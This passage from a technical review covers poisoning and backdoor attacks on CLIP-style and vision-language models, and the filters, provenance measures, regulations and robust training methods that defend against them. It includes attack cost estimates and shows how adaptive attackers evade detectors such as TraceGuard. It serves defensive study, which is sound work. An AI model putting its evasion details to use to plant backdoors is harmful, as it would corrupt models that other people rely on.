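A limit of ten pictures per site would burden the curator far more than the attacker, because it would discard most of the data. LAION-400M's 408 million pictures came from about 5.6 million sites, so the limit would keep at most 56 million, or 14%. Most of the discarded pictures would come from large photo-sharing and blogging services, where people without their own websites publish their pictures. A higher limit would discard less data but also constrain the attacker less.

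An allowlist accepts pictures only from approved sources, such as museums and public archives. This keeps out an attacker with a newly registered domain. But an approved site may let anyone upload pictures, and its domain may lapse, so the curator has to keep checking for both. Whoever writes the list also decides whose pictures are included, and will include archives with money to digitise their collections but probably not a village football club.

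Carlini and colleagues' suggestion of accepting a pair only if it appears on several websites works differently, because an attacker must place each poison on all of them. With $k$ sites required and a limit of $m$ pictures per site, the number of sites the attacker needs is at least

$$\max\left(k,\left\lceil\frac{kn}{m}\right\rceil\right)$$

where max means the larger of the two numbers and the brackets mean rounding up. For 300 poisons, a limit of ten and five required sites, that comes to 150 sites, or $1,500 a year. Without the limit, five sites would be enough, since the same five can host every poison. Even with both rules, a targeted attack with three poisons needs only five sites, at a cost of $50.

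The sites that carry an image and its caption also have to be independent, which is hard to establish. One person can register many domains under different names, or buy a lapsed domain that has a respectable history. Newspapers that reprint an agency photograph count as many sources even though they all copied one. Captions vary between sites, so the curator must accept approximate matches, which gives an attacker some room to alter them. The curator also has to count the sites before removing duplicates, because removal deletes the copies being counted.

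This rule reduces coverage the most, since most family photographs and pictures of local events and rare species probably appear on only one site. News, advertising and celebrity images would dominate what remains. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a web-scale dataset would survive such a rule, or how well a model trained on the remainder would work.

### Documentation

Curators can't limit or compare sources unless they know what the sources are. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues propose that every dataset come with written answers to standard questions about who made it and why, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The most useful answers for defending against poisoning are the crawl and download dates, the exact filters, and the source of each picture. If someone later finds poisoned pictures in COYO-700M,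 users of a dataset that draws on it, such as MONET, can remove the affected pictures only if that dataset's records show which ones came from COYO-700M.

Records of where a dataset came from are often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them and that more than half of the licences given were wrong. These figures cover only text licences, but they give little reason to expect better records of where images came from. A datasheet also contains only what the dataset's makers report, and they may not know that some of their images are poisoned.

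### Signed pictures

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a picture. A camera or editing program writes statements about the picture, such as which device took it and what edits were made. It adds a cryptographic hash of the picture and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company, device or person, and anyone can verify the signature.

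A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed these statements about this picture and that neither has changed since, but not that the statements are true or that the signer was authorised to use the key. A picture with a truthful record can still be harmful. An attacker could print the checkerboard on stickers, put them on real bananas and photograph them with a signing camera, producing clean-label poisons with accurate records.

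Signatures are more useful for tracing, because a curator who finds one poisoned picture can remove everything signed with the same key. A dataset could also list the expected signer of each picture. If a website then resized a picture and signed the new version, someone using the dataset could accept it even though its hash had changed. This might save some of the harmless pictures that a strict hash check rejects.

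Few scraped images currently carry a signed record of origin that a curator could check. C2PA published the first version of its standard for these records in January 2022, and DataComp's pool comes from crawls between 2014 and 2022, so almost none of its images can have carried one. Many websites also strip metadata when they resize or recompress an upload. There seems to be no reliable count of how often signed records survive on the pages that crawlers visit. A curator can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing signature, and requiring one would exclude nearly all images on the web, including those from older cameras and phones.

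As with a hash check, users have to verify the signature on the original file, before the download program shrinks it. The standard lets users recover a lost record through an invisible watermark or a perceptual fingerprint, but the fingerprint has the same weakness as a perceptual hash.

### Proving which data trained a model

Someone who downloads a model may want proof that its maker trained it on the documented data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a procedure in which the trainer gives a verifier the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The trainer also commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so nobody can choose a convenient order afterwards.

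The verifier can repeat a stretch of training between two saved copies of the model and check that the result matches. Repeating all the training would take as much computation as training the model again, so the verifier also uses a test that needs less. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. If the trainer claims to have used certain examples between two saved copies, the later copy should show this improvement on them. In experiments with language models, these methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

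The procedure is meant to catch a dishonest trainer. It works best at showing that declared examples were used. A few hundred undeclared examples would be much harder to notice unless the verifier happened to repeat the stretch of training that used them. The procedure also doesn't help when an honest trainer has unknowingly used poisoned data, because the proof will correctly confirm that the model learned from the poisoned dataset.

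### Official guidance and law

Several official texts now deal with data poisoning, but only some of them create legal duties.

| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, from CISA, the NSA and partner agencies (May 2025) | Advice | Reliable sources, records of origin, hashes and digital signatures |
| *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US standards institute NIST (March 2025) | Voluntary reference | Definitions of attacks, possible defences and their limits |
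| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding for high-risk systems once it applies | Data quality, including how the data was collected and where it came from |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems once it applies | Accuracy, robustness and security, including measures against data poisoning |

The joint guidance from CISA and the NSA, the American agencies for cybersecurity and signals intelligence, is the most practical of these texts, though it is not legally binding. It advises organisations to use hash checks, record where data came from and how it changed, and authenticate trusted revisions with digital signatures.

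NIST's document gives researchers and companies a shared vocabulary, though they aren't required to use it. It distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model generally from targeted poisoning and from backdoors, and it treats cleaning the training data and changing the training method as different kinds of defence.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, border control or medical devices. It requires suitable practices for managing training data, including its collection and origin. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A provider who filtered harshly to keep out poisoned images could therefore fail the representativeness requirement if the filter removed too many pictures of the people the system is meant to serve.

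Article 15 explicitly mentions poisoning and requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. It also covers attacks on pre-trained components, which matters to a company that builds a medical product on a downloaded CLIP model. Neither article prescribes a hash check, a filter or a maximum poisoning rate.

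The EU has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. They will fall on the companies that supply high-risk systems, so a group that only publishes a list of image addresses for research will have no duty under these two articles to check it for poison.

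## Experiments on finding poisoned images in a training set

The caption filters that LAION and DataComp use score each image-caption pair separately, so a poisoned image with a plausible caption can pass. Most poison detectors instead compare pairs with one another. One poisoned image may look ordinary, but an attack usually needs many, and they must have something in common for a model to learn from them.

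To test a detector, researchers plant poisoned images in a dataset and count how many of them the detector finds and how many clean images it flags.

### Early detectors for labelled datasets

In 2018, two teams published detectors for datasets like ImageNet, where each picture is labeled with one class. Both methods train a model on the suspect data, then examine how that model represents the pictures in each class.

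Activation clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, sorts the model's representations of the images in a class into two clusters. If someone has planted patched buses in the banana class, the model recognises real bananas by their shape and colour but the buses by their patch, so the two kinds of image tend to fall into separate clusters. The smaller cluster is suspicious. A class without poison usually splits more evenly.

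Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, gives each picture in a class a score:

$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $\bar r$ is the average embedding of its class, and $v$ is the direction in which the class's embeddings vary most (the top singular vector of the centred embeddings). Pictures that lie far from the average along this direction get high scores, and the defender removes them.

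This works because a group of poisons increases the variance of the class in one direction. Suppose clean embeddings have a variance of 1 in every direction, poisons make up a tenth of the class, and the average poison lies 5 units from the average clean picture. The poisons then add $0.1\times0.9\times5^2=2.25$ to the variance along the line between the two averages, which makes that line the direction of greatest variation. The poisons lie about 4.5 units from the class average and score about 20, while a typical clean picture scores about 1.

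The calculation depends on having class labels. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, poisons all labeled "banana" could make up only 0.01% of the dataset but about 9% of the banana class. CLIP's training data has no classes, so the same poisons would be 0.01% of one undivided set. They would add only 0.0025 to the variance, too little to distinguish them from ordinary variation.

Both methods also assume that a model represents poisoned pictures differently from clean ones. Tan and Shokri (2020) and Qi and colleagues (2023) challenged this assumption with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Their attacks made the representations of poisoned and clean pictures overlap while keeping the backdoor effective. A backdoor can therefore work without this difference, although it commonly produces one.

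### Rare poisons as local outliers

Huang and colleagues looked for a sign of poisoning that doesn't depend on classes. Their detector, which also found the birthday-cake pictures, searches for images whose embeddings have unusually few other embeddings nearby.

The defender trains a CLIP model on the suspect dataset. For each image, the defender then draws a random batch of 2,048 image-text pairs and finds the 16 image or text embeddings nearest to the image's own. The image's score is based on comparing the density of embeddings around it with the density around those neighbours.

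Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

An image scores about 1 if its surroundings are as crowded as those of its neighbours, and higher if it is more isolated than they are.

For a small example, suppose that each embedding is a single number and $k$ is 2. Five clean images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one poison lies at 10. The clean image at 2 has neighbours at 1 and 3. All three have a second-nearest neighbour one unit away, so the image scores 1. The poison's nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its own distance is 7. Their distances are 2 and 1, which gives

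$$\text{SLOF}_2(10)=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac72+\tfrac71\right)=5.25$$

Now suppose the attacker adds two more poisons, at 11 and 12. The poison at 10 then has close neighbours, and its score drops to 1.5, which is lower than the clean image at 0, with a score of 2. The detector therefore works best when poisons are too rare to be one another's neighbours.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains on average only 0.2 other poisons, so a poison's 16 nearest neighbours are almost all clean images. Training has moved the poison away from clean images, so these neighbours are closer to one another than to the poison.

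Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Huang and colleagues raised the rate of the patch attack to 5%, which puts about 100 poisons in each batch, and the detector still worked almost perfectly. It failed only at 10%, and it worked again when they compared each image with 256 neighbours instead of 16. They also observed that poisoned images occupy a sparser region than clean images do.

### How well the outlier detector worked

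Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on 2.3 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, using two image networks, the older ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table gives some of the results. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned image a higher score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success, ResNet-50 | AUC, ResNet-50 | Attack success, transformer | AUC, transformer |
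|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (transformer: 0.1%) | 100% | 99.86% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.07% | 95.0% | 97.1% | 19.0% | 71.5% |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 98.7% | 36.2% | 86.2% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.01% | 100% | 99.96% | 100% | 98.5% |

The clean-label patch was hardest to detect on both networks. Its poisoned images are correctly labelled, so the embedding of a patched banana probably stays closer to those of clean bananas than the embedding of a patched bus labelled as a banana would. The difficulty on the transformer doesn't seem to be explained by the model learning too little of the trigger, although the attack succeeded only 19% of the time. Another attack in the same experiments, which warps the picture slightly, succeeded only 12% of the time, and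 the detector still reached an AUC of 96.6%.

An AUC close to 100% can still mean many false alarms when poisons are rare. With ResNet-50, catching 95% of the patch poisons meant flagging 0.25% of the clean images. In a dataset of 2.3 million, that is roughly 5,750 clean images flagged for about 220 poisons. Catching the same share of the clean-label poisons meant flagging 11% of the clean images with ResNet-50 and 79% with the transformer. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other network on what remains.

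They also tested whether filtering stops the attacks. They removed the 10% of the data that scored highest on a variant of the score that allows for the local geometry of the embeddings, then trained a new model on the rest. Seven of the nine attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time. The success rate of the attack that used a photographic colour filter as a trigger fell from 78.7% to 9.6%, and that of the attack with three triggers and several targets fell from 74.7% to 15.0%.

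The filtered models lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute the small size of the loss to useless pictures in Conceptual Captions, such as notices that an image is no longer available, which also score as outliers. For the patch attack, removing 1% of the data was enough.

### Limits of the outlier tests

The models in these experiments classified only about 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 79.2% for the model trained on DataComp-1B. A stronger model's embeddings might be arranged differently, and the detector depends on that arrangement. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing two other datasets, Conceptual Captions 12M and RedCaps, a collection of captioned pictures from Reddit. Some models trained on these datasets reached 27% to 30%, though both datasets are still far smaller than LAION-400M. The AUC for the patch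 attack was 99.5% on Conceptual Captions 12M and 93.7% on RedCaps. For the clean-label patch, it was just under 90% on both.

The detector also needs a first model trained on the suspect data. Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but training the model took about 100 processor-hours. A company filtering a web-scale dataset would have to train CLIP once to find the poisons and again to get a usable model. A smaller first model would take less compute to train, but its embeddings would presumably reveal the poisons only if it still learned the backdoor.

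Huang and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, in which the attacker controls the training of the first model and penalises it whenever poisons receive high outlier scores. The AUC rose slightly, from 99.86% to 100%. They argue that an attacker can make poisons blend in with one set of neighbours but can't prepare for every random batch. The experiment tests only one way of using control over training, which an outsider wouldn't have. An outsider would have to hide the poisons by choosing different pictures and captions, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

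### TraceGuard's six measurements

Li and colleagues note that an attacker can make every poisoned pair look plausible, but that the pairs together must still push the model towards the attacker's goal for the attack to succeed. TraceGuard, the filter they published in September 2026, checks for traces of this shared push.

Suppose that a group of poisons shares a pattern $z$, such as a trigger or a repeated phrase. During training, each example produces a gradient, which describes how changing the model would change the error on that example. Li and colleagues approximate the group's effect as

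$$I(z)=-p_z\,\langle \nabla J,\ \bar g_z\rangle$$

Here $p_z$ is the share of the poisons that carry the pattern, $\bar g_z$ is the average gradient of those poisons, and $\nabla J$ is the direction of change that most strengthens the attack. The minus sign appears because training moves a model against the gradient. If the poisons' gradients point in different directions, they cancel and the effect is small. An effective attack therefore needs a pattern that recurs across the poisons and gradients that point in similar directions.

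The defender can't calculate this quantity without knowing which examples are poisoned. TraceGuard instead takes six measurements that may reflect it, using embeddings from a public CLIP model. Unlike the outlier detector, TraceGuard doesn't require training a model on the suspect data.

| Measurement | What the software calculates | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How similar a caption is to the captions of the 10 most similar pictures | Low |
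| Text-to-image support | How similar a picture is to the pictures with the 10 most similar captions | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether moving to similar pictures and then to similar captions leads to different pairs from moving in the opposite order | High |
| Image-text support gap | How much less the 10 neighbours resemble the pair in one medium than in the other | High |
| Phrase frequency | What share of the dataset contains the caption's most common short phrase | High |
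| Erasure gain | How much image-to-text support rises when the software deletes a phrase from the caption | High |

Take the patched bus with a caption about a banana. The pictures most like it show other buses, and their captions mention buses. Say that these neighbours have an average similarity of 0.8 to the poison as pictures but only 0.2 as captions. Its image-to-text support is then 0.2 and its support gap is at least 0.6. If deleting "banana" raises the similarity of the captions to 0.35, the erasure gain is 0.15. (The numbers are invented.)

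An accidental caption error can produce the same values. Li and colleagues say their mathematics doesn't guarantee that the measurements will separate poisons from clean data, so they tested this by making weaker versions of five attacks with the same number of poisons. The stronger the attack, the further the poisons were from clean data on these measurements. The ordinary CLIP score, by contrast, identified at most 13% of the poisons in the strongest version of each attack while flagging 5% of clean examples.

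No single measurement worked for every attack. At the same false positive rate, neighbour disagreement found 90% of the poisons in one attack, and phrase frequency found all of them in another. For BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its visual trigger, the best of the six measurements found only 28%.

### Combining the rankings

TraceGuard ranks every pair on each of six measurements, then combines the results into five final rankings. The first combines the two kinds of support. The second uses each pair's more suspicious position on erasure gain or phrase frequency, and the third does the same with erasure gain and the support gap. The fourth uses neighbour disagreement alone, and the fifth uses each pair's most suspicious position on any of the six measurements.

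The software counts how many of the five rankings place each pair in their top 10%. It then chooses one ranking as a starting point, favouring the one whose highest-ranked pairs also rank high in the others.

Next, it has to decide how much to remove without knowing the poisoning rate. It tries a fixed series of cut-offs between 1% and 70% of the dataset. For each cut-off $p$, it calculates the contrast $c$, which is the average count among the pairs above the cut-off minus the average among the rest. It requires a contrast of at least 1 and picks the cut-off with the largest value of

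$$p\,(c-2)$$

Suppose the contrast is 4.0 at a cut-off of 1%, 3.5 at 5% and 2.6 at 10%. The three values are 0.020, 0.075 and 0.060, so the software starts with the top 5%.

The software can then revise this list in two ways. If many pairs on the list share a phrase that is rare in the rest of the dataset, the revised list can consist of all the pairs that contain it. The software can also narrow the list to a small group whose measurements are well separated from those below. It uses a revised list only if the list's contrast is at least 1, then removes every pair on the final list.

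These revisions greatly improve detection of some attacks. Against MP-Nav, which teaches a chatbot to mistake one concept for another, they raised the share of poisons found from 5% to 100% and reduced the share of clean examples removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

### TraceGuard's results

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on the same 19 attack set-ups as the CLIP-score filter. These were the eight attacks on models that match images with text, nine on the fine-tuning of models that write about pictures, and two designed for models trained only on pictures. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. It found at least 90% of the poisons in every set-up. The best of the other filters by this measure uses a vision-language model to judge whether each picture fits its text. It removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean examples.

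After training on the filtered data, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the set-ups and at most 10% in 17. Filtering failed against ToxicTextCLIP and TokenSwap. ToxicTextCLIP's success rate hardly changed (93.1% before filtering and 94.0% after) because the few remaining poisons were enough for the attack to work. TokenSwap, which makes models confuse the relations between objects, still succeeded 39.2% of the time.

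Li and colleagues also removed the same number of examples at random, to check whether discarding that much data weakens an attack regardless of which examples are removed. The success rate of the BadCLIP++ attack was 88.8% after random removal and 4.2% after TraceGuard. Averaging all six measurements into a single ranking also worked badly, leaving success rates between 24% and 100% on five attacks for which the full method left at most 3.2%.

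After filtering, some models' accuracy on their ordinary tasks fell by as much as 18.8 percentage points. In the two worst cases, accuracy fell by about as much when Li and colleagues removed only the poisons and kept every clean example, so false alarms weren't the main cause. Training on the poisons had evidently improved the models' performance on their ordinary tasks as well as implanting the attack.

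### Two very different results for one detector

Li and colleagues also ran the local outlier detector on their 19 set-ups, where it found an average of only 7.4% of the poisons. For the patch attack, it found 4.8% of the poisons while flagging 4.95% of the clean images, which is no better than choosing at random. For targeted poisoning, it found none. Huang and colleagues had reported an AUC above 99% for both attacks with ResNet-50.

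The later tests of these two attacks used 100,000 pairs instead of 2.3 million, but that doesn't obviously explain such a gap on its own. The model that supplied the embeddings might also explain it. A model that has learned the backdoor places patched pictures close together and away from the rest, but there is no reason to expect this of a clean public model. If the outlier detector ran on embeddings from a clean or barely backdoored model, the poisoned images would barely have stood out. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, so it is unclear how reliable the detector would be for another team.

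The patch results are hard to interpret for another reason. Attack success fell by 62.5 percentage points after the outlier detector removed less than 5% of the poisons, but by only 37.5 points after TraceGuard removed all of them. Most of the changes reported for this attack are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests that some of the tests used only about eight pictures. The counts of poisons found are much firmer evidence here than the success rates.

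### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of TraceGuard and let them reword captions, alter pictures or do both. Altering the pictures weakened two of the three attacks they tested. When the BadCLIP++ attacker altered the pictures and used four different caption wordings, TraceGuard found only 1% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate without any defence had fallen from 87% to 8%.

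The third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, became harder to detect without becoming less effective. Using two wordings instead of one reduced the share of poisons that TraceGuard found from 100% to 12.7%. Without a defence, the reworded attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 26% for the original, although the success rate varied widely between training runs. After filtering, the reworded attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time, ten times as often as the original.

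TraceGuard also removes data from clean datasets. It discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in those from a single source and 20% of one that mixed four sources in equal parts. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions but only 6% of those from one of the others. A web-scale dataset mixes far more sources, so TraceGuard could wrongly remove much more data from some kinds of site than from others. Its rules always select at least a small part of the dataset, so a flag from TraceGuard is not evidence of an attack.

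Its performance at low poisoning rates is also uncertain. In a separate test with BadCLIP++, it removed 10% of the data at each of four poisoning rates between zero and 5%, but missed every poisoned image. In the main test, it found all the BadCLIP++ poisoned images, even though the reported removal figures imply a poisoning rate of only about 0.3%. A different selection of examples was apparently enough to change the result.

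Changing the public model that supplies the embeddings had equally large effects. With one version of CLIP, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons but none from the C² Attack. With another version, it found 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons and 99.6% of those from the C² Attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which model to choose.

Combining several attacks can also hide some of the poisons. When four attacks contributed equal numbers of poisons to one dataset, TraceGuard found at least 90% of the poisons from three of them but fewer than 1% of those from BadCLIP++. When only BadCLIP++ and the patch attack were present, it found all the BadCLIP++ poisons but missed 95% of those from the patch attack.

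### Starting from verified poisons

TraceGuard and the outlier detector must infer what a poisoned image looks like. A defender who has already confirmed a few poisoned images can instead search for similar ones, much as Thiel searched LAION-5B for pictures similar to known abuse images.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of examples that an expert has verified, some as clean and others as poisoned. It first trains a network on CIFAR-100, an unrelated collection of small labelled pictures, so that pictures with the same label have similar embeddings. It then leaves the network unchanged, because a few dozen verified examples would be too few to train it further.

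For each unverified picture $x$, the software measures its similarity to every verified example $j$, written $\text{sim}(x,j)$. Let $g_j$ be 1 if that example is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The picture's score is a weighted average:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(x,j)}}$$

The number $\tau$, which the software learns in advance, determines how much the closest examples dominate the score. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to a verified poisoned image and 0.7 and 0.5 to two verified clean images. Its score is about 0.87, so it is probably poisoned.

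Han and colleagues tested SAGE on two datasets of small labelled images against seven clean-label attacks, three without a trigger and four backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every test of the three triggerless attacks. It discarded less than 2% of the data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Against the four backdoor attacks, only one other defence had a significantly lower attack success rate than SAGE, and that defence discarded so much data that the resulting model was less than 50% accurate.

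Even a handful of verified poisons helped considerably. Having clean examples from every class mattered more than having many clean examples. This makes SAGE harder to apply to captioned web images, which have no classes.

The main difficulty is finding the first poisons. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one picture in 100 was a poison, so an expert checking at random would soon find one. At the 0.00025% rate of the LAION-400M attack, an expert would have to check an average of 400,000 pictures to find one. Poisons are also hard to recognise. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of those with altered pixels and unchanged labels.

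Other detectors avoid this problem by using only examples an expert has verified as clean, but they are sensitive to the expert's mistakes. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one such detector perform worse than guessing. Unlike these detectors, SAGE also uses any poisons the expert recognises.

### A detector trained on known attacks

Defenders can also train a detector on poisoned images they make themselves. In June 2026, Gupta and Passerone proposed a Poisoned Data Detector for checking web images before they enter a training set. They altered images using three known attack methods and computed embeddings of the altered and clean images with ImageBind, a public model. They then trained a standard classifier to tell the two apart from their embeddings.

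One study compared 20 detectors, made by training four types of classifier on different shares of the data, from 10% to 50%. It tested them on 176,200 images from three datasets, including collections of faces that differed from the training data. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, performed best on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

Like LightShed, this detector learns from pairs that the defender can make with known tools. Testing it on a new set of images shows whether it works on different subjects, but not whether it detects new kinds of attack. Gupta and Passerone plan for new attacks by adding a detector for each, which requires someone to identify the attack first.

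### What the error rates would mean at web scale

Nobody has published a test of these detectors on hundreds of millions of images. TraceGuard's main steps took about three to four hours on 591,753 pairs, the largest dataset in its timing tests. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, 400 million pairs would take roughly three months on the same hardware. A large company could shorten this by using more machines.

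The following example applies published error rates to a hypothetical dataset of 400 million images, of which 40,000 (0.01%) are poisoned.

| Published result applied to the example | Poisons left | Clean images discarded |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-score filter, average in Li and colleagues' tests | 25,400 | 18.2 million |
| TraceGuard, average of 19 set-ups | 640 | 21.6 million |
| TraceGuard against ToxicTextCLIP | 3,500 | 16.6 million |
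| TraceGuard against BadCLIP++ in the low-rate tests | 40,000 | 40 million |
| Outlier detector against the patch, as measured by Huang and colleagues | 2,000 | 1.0 million |
| Outlier detector against the patch, as measured by Li and colleagues | 38,100 | 19.8 million |

At its average error rates, TraceGuard would leave 640 poisoned images in the training set, and nobody has shown that an attack with that many would fail. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 replaced images for each target on LAION-400M, where six of the ten targeted attacks succeeded, but they chose that number and did not show that it was the minimum needed.

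The attacker can also plant more poisons, and would need to plant 62,500 to have 1,000 left after filtering. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 200,000 pictures in LAION-400M, although few would have had captions that suited any one target. If all 200,000 were usable, 3,200 would remain after filtering. An attacker who planted only 1,000 would be left with 16, so at these rates the filter would seriously hinder a small attack.

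Losing 21.6 million clean images would probably reduce a model's overall accuracy only slightly, because they make up about a twentieth of the dataset. Accuracy could fall more for particular subjects or communities if most of the discarded images came from a few kinds of source, as they did in the mixed dataset.

An auditor could also search the discarded images, where about one in 550 would be a poison, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole dataset. An inspector who recognised every poison would have a 95% chance of finding one after viewing about 1,650 of these images, which would take less than half an hour at one second each. An inspector who recognised only 14% of poisons, roughly the highest rate consistent with the study of professional annotators, would need to view about 11,800, which would take a little over three hours. Any poisons found this way could serve as the verified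 examples that SAGE requires. Nobody seems to have tried combining these steps, and the approach would fail if the first filter missed the attack entirely, as TraceGuard did in the low-rate tests of BadCLIP++.

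## Experiments on training that limits the effect of poison

Filters can miss enough poison for an attack to succeed, as TraceGuard did with ToxicTextCLIP. Robust training methods are designed for data that still contains some poison. They change the training procedure so that the model doesn't learn from the poisoned examples, or forgets what it learned from them.

### Examples the model learns too quickly

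In 2021, Yige Li and colleagues published Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a training method for labelled datasets that finds examples the model learns unusually fast. Clean pictures of bananas vary in shape, colour and background, but a trigger patch looks the same in every poisoned picture and always comes with the same label, so the model's error on poisoned pictures tends to fall sooner. ABL trains the model for a few epochs (passes through the data) and isolates the examples with the lowest error. It then trains the model to do worse on those examples, which weakens the link between the patch and the label.

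*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested ABL on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. ABL cut the success rate of a patch attack from 93.8% to 1.1%. An attack that slightly warps the picture still succeeded 81.2% of the time, and two attacks that change only labels succeeded almost every time, presumably because there was no patch to learn quickly. Across 11 attacks, ABL lowered the average success rate from 97.2% to 43.7% and clean accuracy from 91.7% to 87.5%.

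Huang and colleagues tested the same clue on CLIP by ranking image-caption pairs by their average error over the first ten epochs. For the patch attack on ResNet-50, the AUC was only 28%. They suggest that the error is noisy because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. A photograph captioned "a city bus" is harder to match in a batch with other buses than in a batch of kitchens and dogs.

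Noise alone would give an AUC of about 50%. An AUC of 28% means that the patched pairs usually had a higher error than clean ones, so CLIP was learning them more slowly. A likely reason, given in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), is that thousands of bus pictures with bus captions all push the model in the same direction, while a bus with a banana caption has no such reinforcement early in training.

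### RoCLIP: borrowing another caption

Yang and colleagues built their defence, RoCLIP, on this slow start. It works as follows:

1. The software fills a pool with random captions, equal in number to 2% of the dataset.
2. In every third epoch, it finds the caption in the pool whose embedding is closest to each image's, and trains on that pair instead of the original one.
3. After each batch, it adds the batch's captions to the pool and drops the oldest.
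4. In the remaining epochs, it trains on the original pairs.

Throughout training, the software also randomly crops, flips, recolours and blurs the images, and replaces, swaps or deletes words in the captions.

In a matching epoch, the patched bus will probably get a caption about a bus or a street. A clean picture of a bus will get a caption from another bus picture, which is less exact than its own but usually still true. The other epochs still pair the patched bus with a caption about bananas, but the researchers argue that an attack must repeat its pairing consistently to succeed.

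"Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks" tests RoCLIP on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The targeted attack added 16 photographs with 50 false captions each, which made up 0.08% of the data. An ordinary CLIP model misclassified 15 of the 16 photographs as the attacker intended, and the RoCLIP model misclassified two. The backdoor attack added 150 images containing a trigger patch (0.015% of the data). It succeeded 78% of the time against ordinary CLIP and never against RoCLIP.

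RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 6.6%, nearly a third lower than ordinary CLIP's 9.6%, though the researchers describe the two models' zero-shot accuracy as similar. Accuracy rose when they used labelled data to train a simple classifier on RoCLIP's image embeddings. A smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs shows where that gain came from.

| Training method | Targeted attack success | Backdoor success | CIFAR-10 accuracy, trained classifier |
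|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Random alterations only | 12.5% | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.7% | 60.1% |
| Both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Randomly altering the images and captions accounted for all of the accuracy gain and most of the protection. Adding the caption pool stopped the remaining targeted attacks but lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

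### SafeCLIP: delaying the link between image and caption

The same three researchers published SafeCLIP later in 2023, in *Better Safe than Sorry*. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, they had found that one epoch of ordinary training made the poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones. SafeCLIP therefore sorts the pairs before ordinary training begins:

1. For five epochs, the software trains the image network on images alone and the text network on captions alone. Pictures of buses move close together, and so do captions about bananas, but nothing yet links a picture to its caption.
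2. It trains once on all the pairs, adjusting the model about a hundredth as much as usual. This loosely connects large groups, such as bus pictures and bus captions.
3. It measures how well each image now matches its caption and fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores. A pair is "safe" if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve, and "risky" otherwise.
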